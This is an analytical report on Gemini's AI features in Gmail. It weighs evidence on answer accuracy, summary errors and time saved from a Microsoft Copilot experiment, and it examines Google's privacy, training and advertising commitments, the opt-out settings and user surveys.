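The best system, GPT-4o with keyword search, got nearly one answer in five wrong. The search left the right email out of the top five in 12.5% of cases, which can account for at most two-thirds of the wrong answers. In the remaining cases GPT-4o had the right email in front of it and still gave an answer that didn't match the reference. (Some of these mismatches may be faults in the reference answers, which a model also wrote.)

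Keyword search did far better than embeddings, but that probably doesn't count against the search by meaning that Google describes in its white paper. The researchers made questions that had to single out one email among ten similar ones. Such questions will usually name a person or an event, and a keyword search finds names easily. Google's example user can't search by name, because she has forgotten the name of the plumber she is looking for.

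The embedding results also show that a model can sometimes answer correctly when the search misses the intended email. GPT-4o answered about 75% of questions correctly, though the search found the intended email only 54% of the time. The models weren't guessing, because they scored below 5% when given no emails. Other emails probably often contained the same facts.

Several features of the test make it easier than real use. Every question can be answered from a single email, so the test doesn't cover requests such as listing all unpaid invoices. Every question also has an answer, whereas a Gmail user may ask about an email that never arrived, and the system should then say it found nothing. The researchers removed near-identical emails, such as two versions of a flight itinerary, which are common in real inboxes and easy to confuse. They also removed most emails shorter than 50 words, which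 would normally exclude a reply like "Fine, but make it Thursday" even though it may be the only message that answers a question.

However, the study used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024, more than a year before Gemini 3, and Google may have put newer models into Gmail since. The researchers also searched only once for each question, while Google says its business system can search again if it finds too little. Current models should misread fewer emails, and a second search should find some the first missed.

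Gmail today therefore probably gets more than 81% of simple questions like these right, though how many more is a guess. Its accuracy on questions that need several emails could easily be lower. The one-in-five error rate mainly shows that a system can fail fairly often even when the answer is in a single email and the question describes it precisely.

### Errors in summaries

*EnronQA* has little bearing on thread summaries, which need no search. Any error rate measured for Gmail's summaries would also depend heavily on how strict the reviewer was. The three reviewers in *Where did you get that?* disagreed widely about how many contradictions the summaries in that study contained.

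Counting false statements would also miss omissions, and counting every omission would be meaningless because a summary has to leave out most of the thread. The useful figure would be the share of summaries that lead someone to do the wrong thing or fail to do something they needed to do. Measuring this requires knowing what each reader needed from the thread. For example, leaving out Thursday's water shut-off would harm a reader who has guests coming that day, but not one who will be abroad.

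Brandon's report of accurate summaries in 2025 is encouraging, and newer models are unlikely to be worse. But the report is consistent with an error rate of almost zero or of several percent, and whether summaries are worth using depends on which is right.

### The Copilot experiment

The strongest evidence on time saved comes from a randomised experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. In Outlook, Microsoft's email program, Copilot could summarise threads, flag emails that needed a response, answer questions about the inbox and draft messages. These functions are similar to those Google has added to Gmail.

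*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Copilot and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Microsoft asked the firms to keep to the random assignment for six months, but some workers in the other half got Copilot anyway, which would tend to shrink the measured difference. The researchers recorded how long people spent in each program and what they did there, such as replying to an email, but not the content of their work.

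Because chance decided who was offered Copilot, the comparison avoids the self-selection that weakened Google's old figures for Priority Inbox. A difference between the two groups is therefore much more likely to come from Copilot itself.

| Measure | Average before | Change for everyone given access | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email per week | 11.65 hours | −1.29 hours | −3.56 hours |
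| Email time outside working hours per week | 2.19 hours | −0.30 hours | −0.83 hours |
| Email conversations replied to per week | 13.56 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time taken to reply | 16.43 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in video meetings per week | 5.22 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in Word per week | 1.63 hours | No clear change | No clear change |

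Access to Copilot cut time on email by about 11% on average. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimate is 31%. The drop appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the study.

The 11% is the safer figure. It includes the one worker in ten who never opened Copilot and the many who used it now and then, so it measures what happens when a company simply hands out the tool. The estimate for regular users takes an extra step. In simplified form, the researchers divided the average saving by the increase in regular use that access had caused. Their results imply an increase of about 36 percentage points:

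1.29 hours / 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

This assumes that only regular users saved time. If half of the workers used Copilot occasionally and each saved 30 minutes a week, they would add 0.25 hours to the average. The estimate for regular users would then fall to (1.29 − 0.25) / 0.36, or about 2.9 hours. That is still a large saving, but the 31% figure is probably somewhat too high.

The recorded time spent on email could also fall without anyone reading faster, because the researchers measured it in sessions that continued as long as the worker opened another email within 15 minutes. Someone who read one email at 9:00, worked on a spreadsheet and read another at 9:12 was in a single email session the whole time. If Copilot led this person to read both at 9:00, the recorded time would fall by about 12 minutes. Dillon and colleagues found that regular users handled their email in fewer sessions.

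Regular users gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, and having fewer interruptions is a benefit. But part of the measured saving may come from this regrouping rather than from faster reading. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier Microsoft report on the experiment, found that workers who used the tool saved half an hour of reading a week. Its narrower measure probably explains much of the difference between the two reports.

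Workers with Copilot answered about as many conversations as before, and no more slowly, which suggests they didn't cut their email time by ignoring messages. But the researchers couldn't see any content, so they couldn't tell whether the replies were as good, and a wrong answer written quickly would still have counted as time saved.

Time in meetings didn't change, even though workers used Copilot there more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues think this is because a person can change how she reads email on her own, but needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The time saved on email was nearly the same whether many or few of a person's close colleagues had Copilot, which supports this explanation. A Gmail user should likewise be able to benefit even if her correspondents don't use Gemini.

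The result may not fully apply to Gmail. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, although the random assignment and published null results make the study more credible than an ordinary company survey. Copilot ran on older models, so a current assistant could do better. The workers also had Copilot in Word and in meetings, so the experiment can't show which function saved the time, or whether the email functions saved all of it.

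The biggest difference is the amount of email. These workers spent more than a quarter of the working week on it. Someone who spends two hours a week on a personal Gmail account would save about 13 minutes if the 11% applied to her, but it might not, since personal accounts have fewer long threads to summarise. Office workers on Google Workspace can reasonably expect to save an hour or so a week. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Peters would save any time on his six emails.

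### When a summary is worth the risk

The saving and the errors have to be weighed together. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A thread summary saves the reader 60 seconds, 3% of summaries contain a harmful error, and each such error costs 20 minutes to put right, perhaps because the reader turns up on the wrong day. The expected cost of errors is

0.03 × 20 minutes = 0.6 minutes = 36 seconds

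The summary still saves 24 seconds on average. Over 100 summaries, the reader saves 100 minutes and loses 60, for a net gain of 40.

Summaries stop saving time on average when the error rate reaches the time saved per summary divided by the time lost to an error. Here that is 1 minute / 20 minutes, or 5%. The next table shows the average time gained or lost per summary under other assumptions.

| Share with a harmful error | Each error costs 2 minutes | Each error costs 20 minutes | Each error costs 2 hours |
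|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +59 seconds | +48 seconds | −12 seconds |
| 3% | +56 seconds | +24 seconds | −156 seconds |
| 5% | +54 seconds | 0 | −300 seconds |

The seriousness of an error matters as much as its frequency. Even a fairly careless summary is worth reading if the thread is about where to have lunch, but a summary with a 1% error rate loses time on average if the thread is about a visa application.

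A reader can save more time overall by reading the important threads in full. Suppose 20 of the 100 threads concern money, travel or deadlines, and all three harmful errors fall among them. If she reads those 20 in full and relies on summaries for the other 80, she gives up 20 minutes of savings but avoids 60 minutes of trouble, so her net gain doubles from 40 minutes to 80. However, she can't always tell which threads are important without opening them, as Snyder's parking warning shows with its uninformative subject line.

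The example also ignores the mistakes people make when they read threads themselves. If she would make a harmful mistake in 2% of the threads she skimmed herself, the summaries add only one error per hundred threads, and the average gain rises to 48 seconds.

Users will find it hard to judge from experience whether the summaries save more time than their errors waste. At a 3% error rate, 97 out of 100 summaries each save a minute and do no harm, while the other three may cause trouble days later, when the reader could easily blame her own memory. The Copilot experiment would also miss this kind of harm, because it would record the minute saved in Outlook but not 20 minutes spent on the phone rearranging an appointment.

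To be reasonably confident that the error rate was below the 5% break-even point, a reader would have to compare 59 summaries with the original threads and find no harmful errors. At a minute each, checking would take up 59 minutes of the time the summaries were supposed to save.

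## What happens to the mail that Gemini reads

Even a perfectly accurate summary leaves open what Google does with the mail behind it. Arguments about this often treat four activities as one:

- **Processing:** Google's computers read an email to produce a summary, an answer or a draft.
- **Retention:** Google keeps something from that work afterwards.
- **Feature improvement:** Google uses mail, or records of how people handle it, to improve functions such as the spam filter.
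- **Model training:** Google uses mail to adjust Gemini itself, which then writes text for other people.

Google has to process mail to offer the features, but it could do that without the other three. Retention here means keeping extra material, such as prompts, summaries or notes about the user, because Google already stores the emails themselves. Training carries a separate risk because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a private sentence could in principle appear in an answer to a stranger.

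### What Google promises

Google made its clearest promises in its post of April 7, 2026, where it said that it doesn't train its "foundational AI models, including Gemini" on personal emails and that Gemini in Gmail doesn't keep information after completing a request.

The word "foundational" refers to large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, so the promise doesn't rule out training a smaller model on mail for one feature, as Google has done with Smart Compose.

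Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* contains more detailed commitments. In a copy from October 2026, Google promises all users that it won't train the models behind Gemini, Search and other outside systems on their Workspace data "without permission". It also promises people with Google AI plans that Gemini in Gmail doesn't use their content to train or improve generative AI models, and that it doesn't store their prompts or its output without their permission.

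Free users also have thread summaries and Help Me Write, but Google doesn't make those last two promises to them. Their mail is probably treated the same way, since the April post doesn't distinguish between free and paying users.

On its privacy page for administrators, Google promises organisations that, without permission, no human will review their content and Google won't use it to train generative AI outside their domain.

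### Using mail to improve features

While smart features are on, Google may use a user's data to improve them. Google says on its settings help page that turning a feature off stops this from then on, but that the "learnings" may persist even if the user deletes the emails.

How much this matters depends on what Google has learned. If thousands of people reject the suggestion "Best regards" and Google makes it appear less often, deleting one person's mail wouldn't reverse the change, but nobody could learn anything about that person from it. A small language model trained on messages is harder to assess because it might have memorised a rare phrase. Google gives examples of both kinds of learning. It combines or anonymises records of people accepting spelling suggestions or reporting spam, and it says aggregated Gmail data helped it develop Smart Compose.

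Google's help pages seem to conflict on whether Google uses people's data to improve Gemini. According to the settings page, Google may use data to improve its smart features, which include Gemini in Workspace. The commitments page rules out using content to improve Gemini. Both can be true if Google uses the data to improve only the software around the model, such as the program that selects emails for an answer, but Google doesn't explain the difference.

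In Europe, Google relies on consent as its legal basis for providing smart features but on "legitimate interests" for improving them, which data protection law allows without asking users first. Someone who turns on a smart feature therefore also allows Google to use their mail to improve it, and the help page describes no separate switch for that.

### The November 2025 dispute

Seven weeks before the January launch, many people came to believe that Google was already training Gemini on their mail. On November 19, 2025, Dave Jones, who makes electronics videos as EEVblog, posted on X that Google had automatically opted Gmail users in to letting it use private messages and attachments "to train AI models". He told users to turn off smart features in two places. PiunikaWeb reported that his post had drawn hundreds of thousands of likes and that a step-by-step guide by Luiza Jarovsky also spread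 widely. The security company Malwarebytes also published instructions for turning the settings off. A proposed class action in California, filed a few days earlier, added to the suspicion.

Google responded in a November 21 post that it hadn't changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for many years, and that it didn't use Gmail content to train Gemini. BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* (2025) reproduces the post.

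Malwarebytes then corrected its article, writing that it had "contributed to a perfect storm of misunderstanding". It explained that the settings weren't new, but that Google had recently reworded them and made them more prominent, which led many people to think Google might be using their mail for training. Spam Resource's *No, Google is not using your Gmail inbox to train Gemini* (2025) also suggested that a change to the settings pages may have started the rumour.

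Jones was right that Google had turned these settings on for people who never chose them. ZDNet checked three accounts, two of which it had created for the test, and found all the settings on. BGR's writer checked an account where he had turned them off long before and found them still off, which fits Google's claim that it hadn't changed anyone's choices.

Jones was very probably wrong about training, but neither check could test the claim. The corrections relied on Google's own statements, since outsiders can't inspect its training data.

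### AI Inbox and the promise not to keep data

In the April post, Google writes that Gemini "only processes what you ask for, then leaves your inbox". That description fits when a user presses "Summarize this email", but AI Inbox has to go through new mail without a fresh request each time.

Google also has to store the text that AI Inbox shows. The page gives the time of its last refresh and has a button for getting newer results, so the text can be written before the user's visit and must be kept until then. Gmail has to record which to-dos the user has marked as done, or they would return at the next refresh. In January, Google told Android Authority that it also checks whether the user has read, archived or deleted the email behind a task.

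Most likely, Gemini keeps nothing between refreshes but Gmail stores the results. Reading an email doesn't change a language model's internal settings, so the model can start afresh each time while an ordinary database holds the list. Google's statement would then be true of Gemini but misleading about AI Inbox, because someone who heard Barnes say that information about the inbox "evaporates" wouldn't expect Google to keep a page of their own bills and medical appointments.

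Google may treat turning on AI Inbox as permission to store the output. Its help page for the feature doesn't give a retention period for to-dos or state whether deleting an email also deletes a to-do based on it.

Search by meaning requires storage too, at least in the business version, because embeddings computed in advance would be useless unless Google kept them.

The additional risk is modest for most people, because anyone who broke into the account could read the original emails. But a list of debts and appointments would save an intruder a lot of searching.

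### The isolated environment and outside audits

At the January briefing, Google told reporters that Gemini would process Gmail requests in an isolated, secure architecture. BGR noted that it was still unclear how long Google would keep the data and whether people might see it. When the AI Inbox beta began, 9to5Google reported that Google called the arrangement "engineered privacy" and that users' information would stay inside a dedicated space.

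If isolation works as described, it should keep one person's mail out of other people's answers and out of training data. It doesn't hide the mail from Google's computers, which have to read a message to summarise it. This is probably why AI Inbox doesn't support encrypted emails.

In the announcements, Google doesn't explain how it enforces the isolation or which employees can bypass it. The boundary has also changed since January, because AI Inbox now uses sources other than Gmail as well.

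Google also writes on its commitments page that independent auditors check its practices against "international standards and best practices", but it doesn't name the auditors or the standards there. The sentence refers to the promises for all users, including the one about training. It comes before the promise not to store prompts and output, so readers can't tell whether an auditor has examined that promise or the isolated environment. An audit can confirm that a company has suitable controls without tracing what happened to every email.

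### Personal Intelligence

Different terms apply when someone connects Gmail to the Gemini app or Google Search through Personal Intelligence, which uses the connected data to personalise Gemini's answers. Google launched it in the Gemini app on January 14, 2026, initially for Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US. It is off by default, and Gmail's own features work without it.

In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes using the feature at a tire shop. Gemini suggested tires suited to his family's road trips, found his licence plate number in a photo and worked out his minivan's trim level from his email.

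*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes the technical side. As with inbox answers, the system first searches for relevant material, because Gemini 3 can take in only 1 million tokens at once. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini may look up the hotel booking, the flight's arrival time and restaurants the user has visited before.

Woodward writes that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox". He says Google trains on limited information, such as prompts and responses, after filtering out or obscuring personal data. In his example, Google wants the model to learn how to find a licence plate number without learning his.

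According to Venkatachary's paper, the training material also includes summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini used to answer prompts. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* says that when an email is brief or particularly relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". Google uses the same wording on its help page for Search.

The promise therefore depends heavily on the word "directly". If a landlord emails a tenant, "The new door code is 4417," and the tenant later asks Gemini for the code, the relevant excerpt is the whole email. Google's terms allow the company to train on that text after taking steps to reduce the personal information in it. One method Google mentions is differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what a model can learn about any one person.

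These steps may well remove the code, but Google doesn't guarantee it, and asks people not to connect apps containing personal or confidential information that they wouldn't want used for training. Almost every inbox contains such information, so few people could follow that advice and still use the feature with Gmail.

| | Gemini features inside a personal Gmail account | Gmail connected to the Gemini app |
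|---|---|---|
| Training generative AI | No, according to Google | Yes, on prompts, responses, summaries, excerpts and inferences |
| Human review | Not covered in Google's Gmail commitments | Yes, for a subset of the data |
| Retention | None after the request, according to Google | Chats kept for 18 months by default; reviewed chats for up to three years |

Turning off the Keep Activity setting in the Gemini app stops Google from training on future chats. But as of August, it also makes the app's Gmail connection unavailable to users, so Gemini can't draw on their mail there, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Temporary chats aren't used for training either, but they aren't personalised.

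To remove Gemini's access to information from Gmail, the user has to disconnect Gmail and delete any chats containing that information, because Gemini can otherwise find it again in either place. Even then, Google keeps chats that reviewers have already seen for up to three years, separated from the user's account.

Woodward asks users to give poor answers a thumbs-down, but Google warns on its help page that after a user submits feedback, reviewers may look at some of that user's inbox.

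An email can also come under the Gemini app's terms even if the app isn't connected to Gmail. If a user has an email open on her phone and asks the app about the screen, she shares a screenshot with the app.

In a November 10 post, *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review*, O'Shei (2026) argues that Google has quietly reversed a promise it made in 2023 that reviewers would never see personal emails. He is right that the current terms allow review, and that a casual question can lead Gemini to fetch an email without the user mentioning Gmail. But the change wasn't new in November. Google's help page for Search already described human review in April. His conclusion about "anyone on a standard consumer account" is also too broad, because someone who only reads thread summaries in Gmail hasn't connected Gmail to the Gemini app.

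### The exception for advertising

In June 2017, Google promised not to scan consumer Gmail to personalise ads (MindLounge, *When AI reads your email*, 2026). On October 16, 2026, Google added an exception to its privacy policy for people who choose to share data from Gmail, Drive or Photos with other Google services that support personalised ads. The policy gives Personal Intelligence as an example.

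A week later, Sood (2026) reported in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that users can disconnect the apps or turn off personalised recommendations, but that data already saved may stay in their Search history.

The exception doesn't cover people who use Gemini only inside Gmail. In January, Google told BGR that it wouldn't use email data from the new features for ads, and the October change doesn't contradict that. Still, a reader could easily miss the exception. The October copy of the commitments page promises without qualification that Google doesn't use Workspace content for advertising, and its warning about Personal Intelligence mentions training but not ads.

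What Gemini infers from emails may matter more than the emails themselves. Venkatachary gives the example of a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets. Gemini might conclude that the user likes the music when he had bought the tickets for his brother. The user can correct this mistake if it appears in an answer, but if it influenced an ad, he might never find out why he saw the ad.

### What users can check

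Users can see whether they have connected Gmail to the Gemini app or Search, and can read and delete the chats that Google has saved in their activity history. Google also keeps old versions of its privacy policy online, so anyone can compare the wording before and after October 16.

Gmail users can't check whether Google has deleted a prompt, who has looked at a message or what went into Gemini's training data. To test whether their mail was used for training, a user could email themselves an invented phrase and later ask a new Gemini model, without access to the mail, to complete it. But a failure to complete it would prove little, because models don't memorise most of the text they train on, especially text that appears only once.

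Google's claim that it doesn't train Gemini on mail used only inside Gmail is still very probably true. Google has made the claim specifically and repeatedly, and a lie would expose it to lawsuits and regulatory action. It has also disclosed that it trains on excerpts from some inboxes through connected apps, and it would have little reason to publish this if it were secretly training on whole inboxes.

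The promise about retention is less credible, at least for AI Inbox, because the feature couldn't work as it does without storing its results. Google can also change any of these promises. Someone who connected Gmail in January, after reading that Google didn't use its contents for ads, would have had to notice one new clause in the privacy policy nine months later to learn of the change.

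## On by default: the settings and how users reacted

Users who don't trust Google's promises about mail can stop Gemini from working on theirs, but Gmail has no single button for this. Gemini depends on three smart feature settings that also control functions much older than Gemini. Outside Europe and Japan, these settings are on by default.

### What each setting controls

A Google page for administrators lists the functions that each setting controls. The table combines that list with the requirements Google gives for individual Gemini features.

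| Setting | What it lets Google do | Gemini features that need it | What else stops when it is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Use data from these three apps to provide features inside them | Thread summaries, inbox answers | Sorting into Primary, Social and Promotions tabs; Smart Compose; Smart Reply; cards with travel and parcel details |
| Smart features in Google Workspace | Use data from the Workspace apps across all of them | Thread summaries, inbox answers, AI Inbox, writing tools, the Gemini side panel | Flights and invitations from Gmail in Calendar; personalised search in Drive; Gemini in Docs, Sheets and other apps |
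| Smart features in other Google products | Use Workspace data outside Workspace | None inside Gmail; Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app and Search | Restaurant bookings in Maps; tickets and loyalty cards in Wallet |

Thread summaries and inbox answers need both of the first two settings, so turning off either one removes them. Most people who object to Gemini would lose fewer features by turning off only the Workspace setting, because Gmail then keeps its tabs, Smart Compose and parcel cards. Engadget's *How to de-Gemini your Google apps* recommends this, and The Wiert Corner, a personal blog, passes on similar advice from Google's user forum.

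It is less clear what happens to suggested replies. Google still lists the old name, Smart Reply, under the Gmail, Chat and Meet setting, so someone who turns off only the Workspace setting may keep seeing some kind of suggested reply.

TechSpot includes spam filters among the functions of the Gmail, Chat and Meet setting, which is very probably a mistake. Google's list doesn't mention spam, and Gmail also filters it in Europe, where the setting is off by default. Users therefore don't need to keep Gemini on to keep the spam filter.

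### Switching off on a computer or a phone

On a computer:

1. Open Gmail, click the gear icon and choose "See all settings".
2. On the "General" tab, scroll to "Google Workspace smart features" and click "Manage Workspace smart feature settings".
3. Turn off "Smart features in Google Workspace". To keep mail out of Maps, Wallet and Personal Intelligence as well, turn off "Smart features in other Google products". Click "Save".
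4. To turn off the remaining setting, and lose the inbox tabs with it, uncheck "Turn on smart features in Gmail, Chat, and Meet" on the same tab and confirm with "Turn off and reload".

The phone steps are similar, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to opt out and turn off all ‘smart’ AI features*:

1. Open the Gmail app, tap the menu icon, then "Settings", then the account.
2. Tap "Google Workspace smart features" and turn off one or both of the settings there. On an iPhone, tap "Done".
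3. To turn off the Gmail, Chat and Meet setting, uncheck "Smart features" on the account's page.

Someone with two Gmail accounts has to do this twice. Google says on its help page that changes apply wherever the user is signed in, but also that some changes made on a computer don't reach the mobile app, so it makes sense to check both.

Jackson tells readers to recheck their settings every few months, because some users have seen the features turn back on after an update. He may be right about individual cases, but the BGR writer who checked his long-disabled settings in November 2025 found them still off.

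Ellis (2026) reports in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail, and what you lose* that after she turned off smart features, the Gemini icon stayed in the inbox and the assistant returned an error when she sent it a message.

### Work and school accounts

An administrator can decide whether smart features start on or off for an organisation, but each user can then change the setting. An employee can therefore turn off Gemini in her own inbox even if her company wants everyone to have it, or turn the features on if the company's default is off.

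Engadget reports that on a work account, turning off the Workspace setting "does nothing" and that Gemini stays in Docs and Sheets until an administrator removes it. But Google writes on its Workspace Intelligence page that an individual user can turn off the setting "to disable all Gemini in Workspace features". Google's account is more likely to be right about the current product, since it describes a system that launched only in April 2026. Engadget may also have relied on the icons, which Ellis found can remain after the features are off. An employee can check by turning off the setting and asking Gemini for a summary.

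Only administrators on Enterprise Standard, Enterprise Plus and a few education and AI plans have a stronger control. They can turn Gemini off in Gmail alone, for everyone or for one department, and Google describes no way for an employee to reverse it. 9to5Google reported that administrators who looked for the control and couldn't find it were frustrated. In its November 10 post, Google told administrators in general that they could disable Gemini in Gmail, but it linked to instructions that many of them can't follow because their plans don't include the control.

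Alamo (2026), in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*, suggests that small firms in that position list the inboxes that handle client money, health information, payroll or legal matters, and decide on each one separately. He also suggests setting a default that suits most inboxes, changing the exceptions by hand, and telling staff in writing that a person must read every AI draft before it goes out. The written rule matters as much as the setting because anyone can override the default.

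Even the Enterprise control does less than its name suggests. If an administrator turns Gemini off in Drive and Docs, a user can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a spreadsheet she owns. Presumably, if the administrator turns Gemini off in Gmail, Gemini in Docs can still search her mail. To stop that, the administrator also has to remove Gmail as a source for Workspace Intelligence, an option available on many more plans, including Business Starter. Even then, Gemini can use a particular email if the user refers to it.

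### Off by default in Europe and Japan

Google leaves all three settings off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The default depends on where the user lives for a personal account, and on where the organisation has its domain for a work account. A Londoner who works for a Chicago firm may therefore start with the settings on in their work account and off in their personal one.

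In the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, Google cites consent as its legal basis for using people's mail to provide smart features. Turning a setting on counts as consent, and turning it off withdraws it. Japan isn't in that part of the notice, so European law can't fully explain the cautious default.

In an early 2025 version of its instructions, Google's *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, the company explained that if an administrator in these regions set nothing, a pop-up in Gmail would ask users to choose. An American with the default settings gets no such question. (How some US users came to have the settings on in October 2025 is the subject of a lawsuit.)

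The difference also affects thread summaries, which are available "worldwide" but not on by default everywhere. They have worked in German, French and Italian since at least June, but someone in Berlin who has never changed her settings shouldn't see them.

### The complaint about bundling

Engadget objects to how Google has grouped these functions, because people who reject Gemini also lose older tools. Turning everything off removes the inbox categories and, according to Engadget, spelling and grammar correction. The site says this design "actively discourages users from disabling Gemini integration".

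Users who turn off the Gmail, Chat and Meet setting certainly lose the categories, because Google lists that loss. It is less certain that they lose spelling correction, because Google says some features with their own switches stay available, and Engadget itself includes spelling, grammar and autocorrect among the features with such switches.

The route through the Workspace setting also weakens this objection considerably. Ellis complains that email sorting shares a setting with Gemini, but the second method in her guide doesn't affect sorting. The user still loses some features, mainly automatic calendar entries and personalised search in Drive. That is a real loss for a frequent traveller, who may want her flights in Calendar but have no interest in AI summaries.

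Hawkins objects that he can't turn Gemini off in Gmail without losing it in Docs and Sheets. He is right about personal accounts, and *How To Turn Off Gemini In Gmail In Your Google Account* (Kenney, 2026) reported the same at the end of August. Hawkins concedes that a single switch makes sense for people who want no Gemini anywhere. But Google already lets large organisations turn Gemini off app by app, so it can't easily argue that separate settings for Gmail and Docs are impossible.

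Google doesn't appear to have answered either objection directly. In January it pointed out on X that users could opt out, as Harper reported. On its help page, Google presents the split of one older setting into the current two as an improvement that offers "more granular control". On its page about thread summaries, it warns that turning them off also disables AI writing and proofreading in other apps, but it gives no reason for bundling these features.

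One possible reason is that Google sorts the settings by where data goes rather than by whether a function uses AI. Copying a flight from Gmail to Calendar and drafting a document from old emails both move data between apps, so both belong under the Workspace setting. This doesn't explain thread summaries, which use a conversation the user already has open in Gmail. By that logic, summaries should need only the Gmail, Chat and Meet setting, but Google requires the Workspace setting too.

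### Have separate switches appeared since?

According to Ellis, personal accounts still had no separate switch for Gemini in Gmail in mid-November 2026. Google promised in its November 10 post that users can disable thread summaries and Help Me Write, but Alamo points out that Google's help page offers no way to turn off only the summaries.

AI Inbox has its own checkbox, "Show AI Inbox", on the "Inbox" tab of Gmail's settings. Kenney notes that Chrome and Google Photos have separate AI settings, so turning off Gemini in Workspace doesn't affect them. In Docs, users can hide the Gemini bar at the bottom of the page, according to Lafayette College's guidance for its staff and students.

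Hiding the AI Inbox may not stop the processing behind it. Google describes the checkbox as a way to show or hide the view, but doesn't say in its instructions whether Gmail stops preparing the lists when the box is unchecked. This matters to users who object to Gmail compiling a list of their bills and appointments, not just to seeing it.

The gap matters most for thread summaries. Help Me Write and Proofread do nothing until the user asks, so a person who dislikes them can ignore them. Ellis thought she could ignore all of Gemini in the same way, since she writes her own emails and doesn't want to consult a chatbot about them. Then she noticed that Gmail was summarising her mail without being asked, which she found "particularly intrusive".

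### Press and forum reaction

The first reactions in January were mixed. Harper welcomed the opt-out. ITPro's *Google is overhauling Gmail with new Gemini AI features* raised the concern that AI would both read and answer messages, while people contributed only a glance and a tap. Its headline also mentioned the off switch, as many later articles' headlines did.

Complaints returned each time Gemini reached more people. When the summaries reached free accounts worldwide in June, Android Authority told users that Gemini would read their email for them "whether you like it or not". It also warned that turning the features off would stop them from setting Google Tasks reminders by talking to Gemini. Alamo joked that Gemini was "the first assistant I know of that hired itself" after the expansion to all Workspace customers in November.

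These writers describe real annoyances, but their accounts can't show how common those annoyances are. People who are content with a default rarely write about it, and a guide to turning something off attracts readers who already want it off. BGR's tags for Kenney's guide indicate that the idea came from search-keyword tools. That suggests enough people search for how to turn the features off to interest a publisher, but they could be a small or large fraction of Gmail's users.

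Likes are also a poor measure of how users reacted. Jackson's October post had a few hundred. The viral claim of November 2025 that Google was training AI on Gmail drew hundreds of thousands, but even 300,000 people would be only 0.01% of Gmail's three billion users. Most of the rest never saw the post, so the lack of a like doesn't show that they were satisfied.

### What surveys show

The survey Google cited in January doesn't show whether users wanted AI in Gmail, and there seems to be no independent survey of Gmail users about the new features. The best available evidence is therefore about AI and email in general.

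YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) surveyed 1,082 people in the United States in early April. Each person answered questions about 15 tasks chosen at random from a longer list, so fewer people answered about any one task.

| Task | Have used AI for it | Haven't, but would consider it | Would not consider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an email to someone | 20% | 23% | 52% |
| Draft or proofread written content | 24% | 32% | 39% |
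| Provide summaries of text | 30% | 29% | 33% |

More people ruled out having AI write an email to someone than ruled out taking health advice from it (42%). Opposition was 13 points lower when the question was about drafting or proofreading in general. The words "to someone" may have reminded people of the recipient, and the studies of AI-assisted messages suggest that recipients mind getting them.

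Fewer respondents reject summaries, but a third still wouldn't consider using AI for them. Outside Europe and Japan, Gmail shows them summaries anyway unless they turn the feature off. Some would probably change their minds after trying one, and others might object more strongly to a summary of their own mail than to one of a news article. YouGov's question doesn't distinguish between these groups.

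Validity (2026) is the only source here with a figure for people who opted out. In its survey of 1,000 US consumers, 15% said they had turned off AI email features entirely. Random sampling error would be only about two points either way, but the figure has larger problems. The question covered every email provider, and Validity sells email marketing software. The answers also depend on people's memory of their settings, and someone who once closed a pop-up may believe they turned something off.

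Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with Proton's claim that 95% of people never change default settings. Validity's respondents may have overstated what they had done, or AI in email may bother people enough that an unusual number of them change their settings, or both.

The same survey found that 55% of consumers make decisions from an AI summary without reading the full email, though only 10% completely trust summaries to be accurate. This can be reasonable, since a person who doubts a summary can still use it to skip an email about a shoe sale. But Google would be wrong to measure trust in summaries by how much people use them.

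Broader surveys also find unease. EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* cites a YouGov poll for ZDNET and Aberdeen Research in which 31% of US adults said they would drop a product entirely if they couldn't turn off its AI assistant. Far fewer would probably give up an email address they have used for fifteen years, and Gmail does let users turn its AI features off, though the process is awkward. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that more Americans were using chatbots while views of AI leaned negative, even among younger adults. Use of Gemini in Gmail could therefore rise even as dislike of it grows.

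### How strongly defaults shape the choice

Google doesn't appear to have published how many people have turned smart features off, and such a number would be hard to interpret because people tend to keep default settings.

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse tested this in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002). They asked people who had taken an online survey for permission to contact them about further health surveys. When people had to tick a box to agree, about 48% agreed. When they had to tick a box to refuse, about 96% ended up on the contact list.

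If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 48 of every 100 people wanted contact enough to tick a box, and about 4 objected enough to tick one. The other 48 would accept either default. Someone who saw only the results from the second form would have concluded that almost everybody was happy to hear from the researchers.

When the default changed, the question's wording also changed from "notify me" to "do not notify me". In a second experiment, the wording and the default each had a separate effect, so the default explains only part of the 48-point gap.

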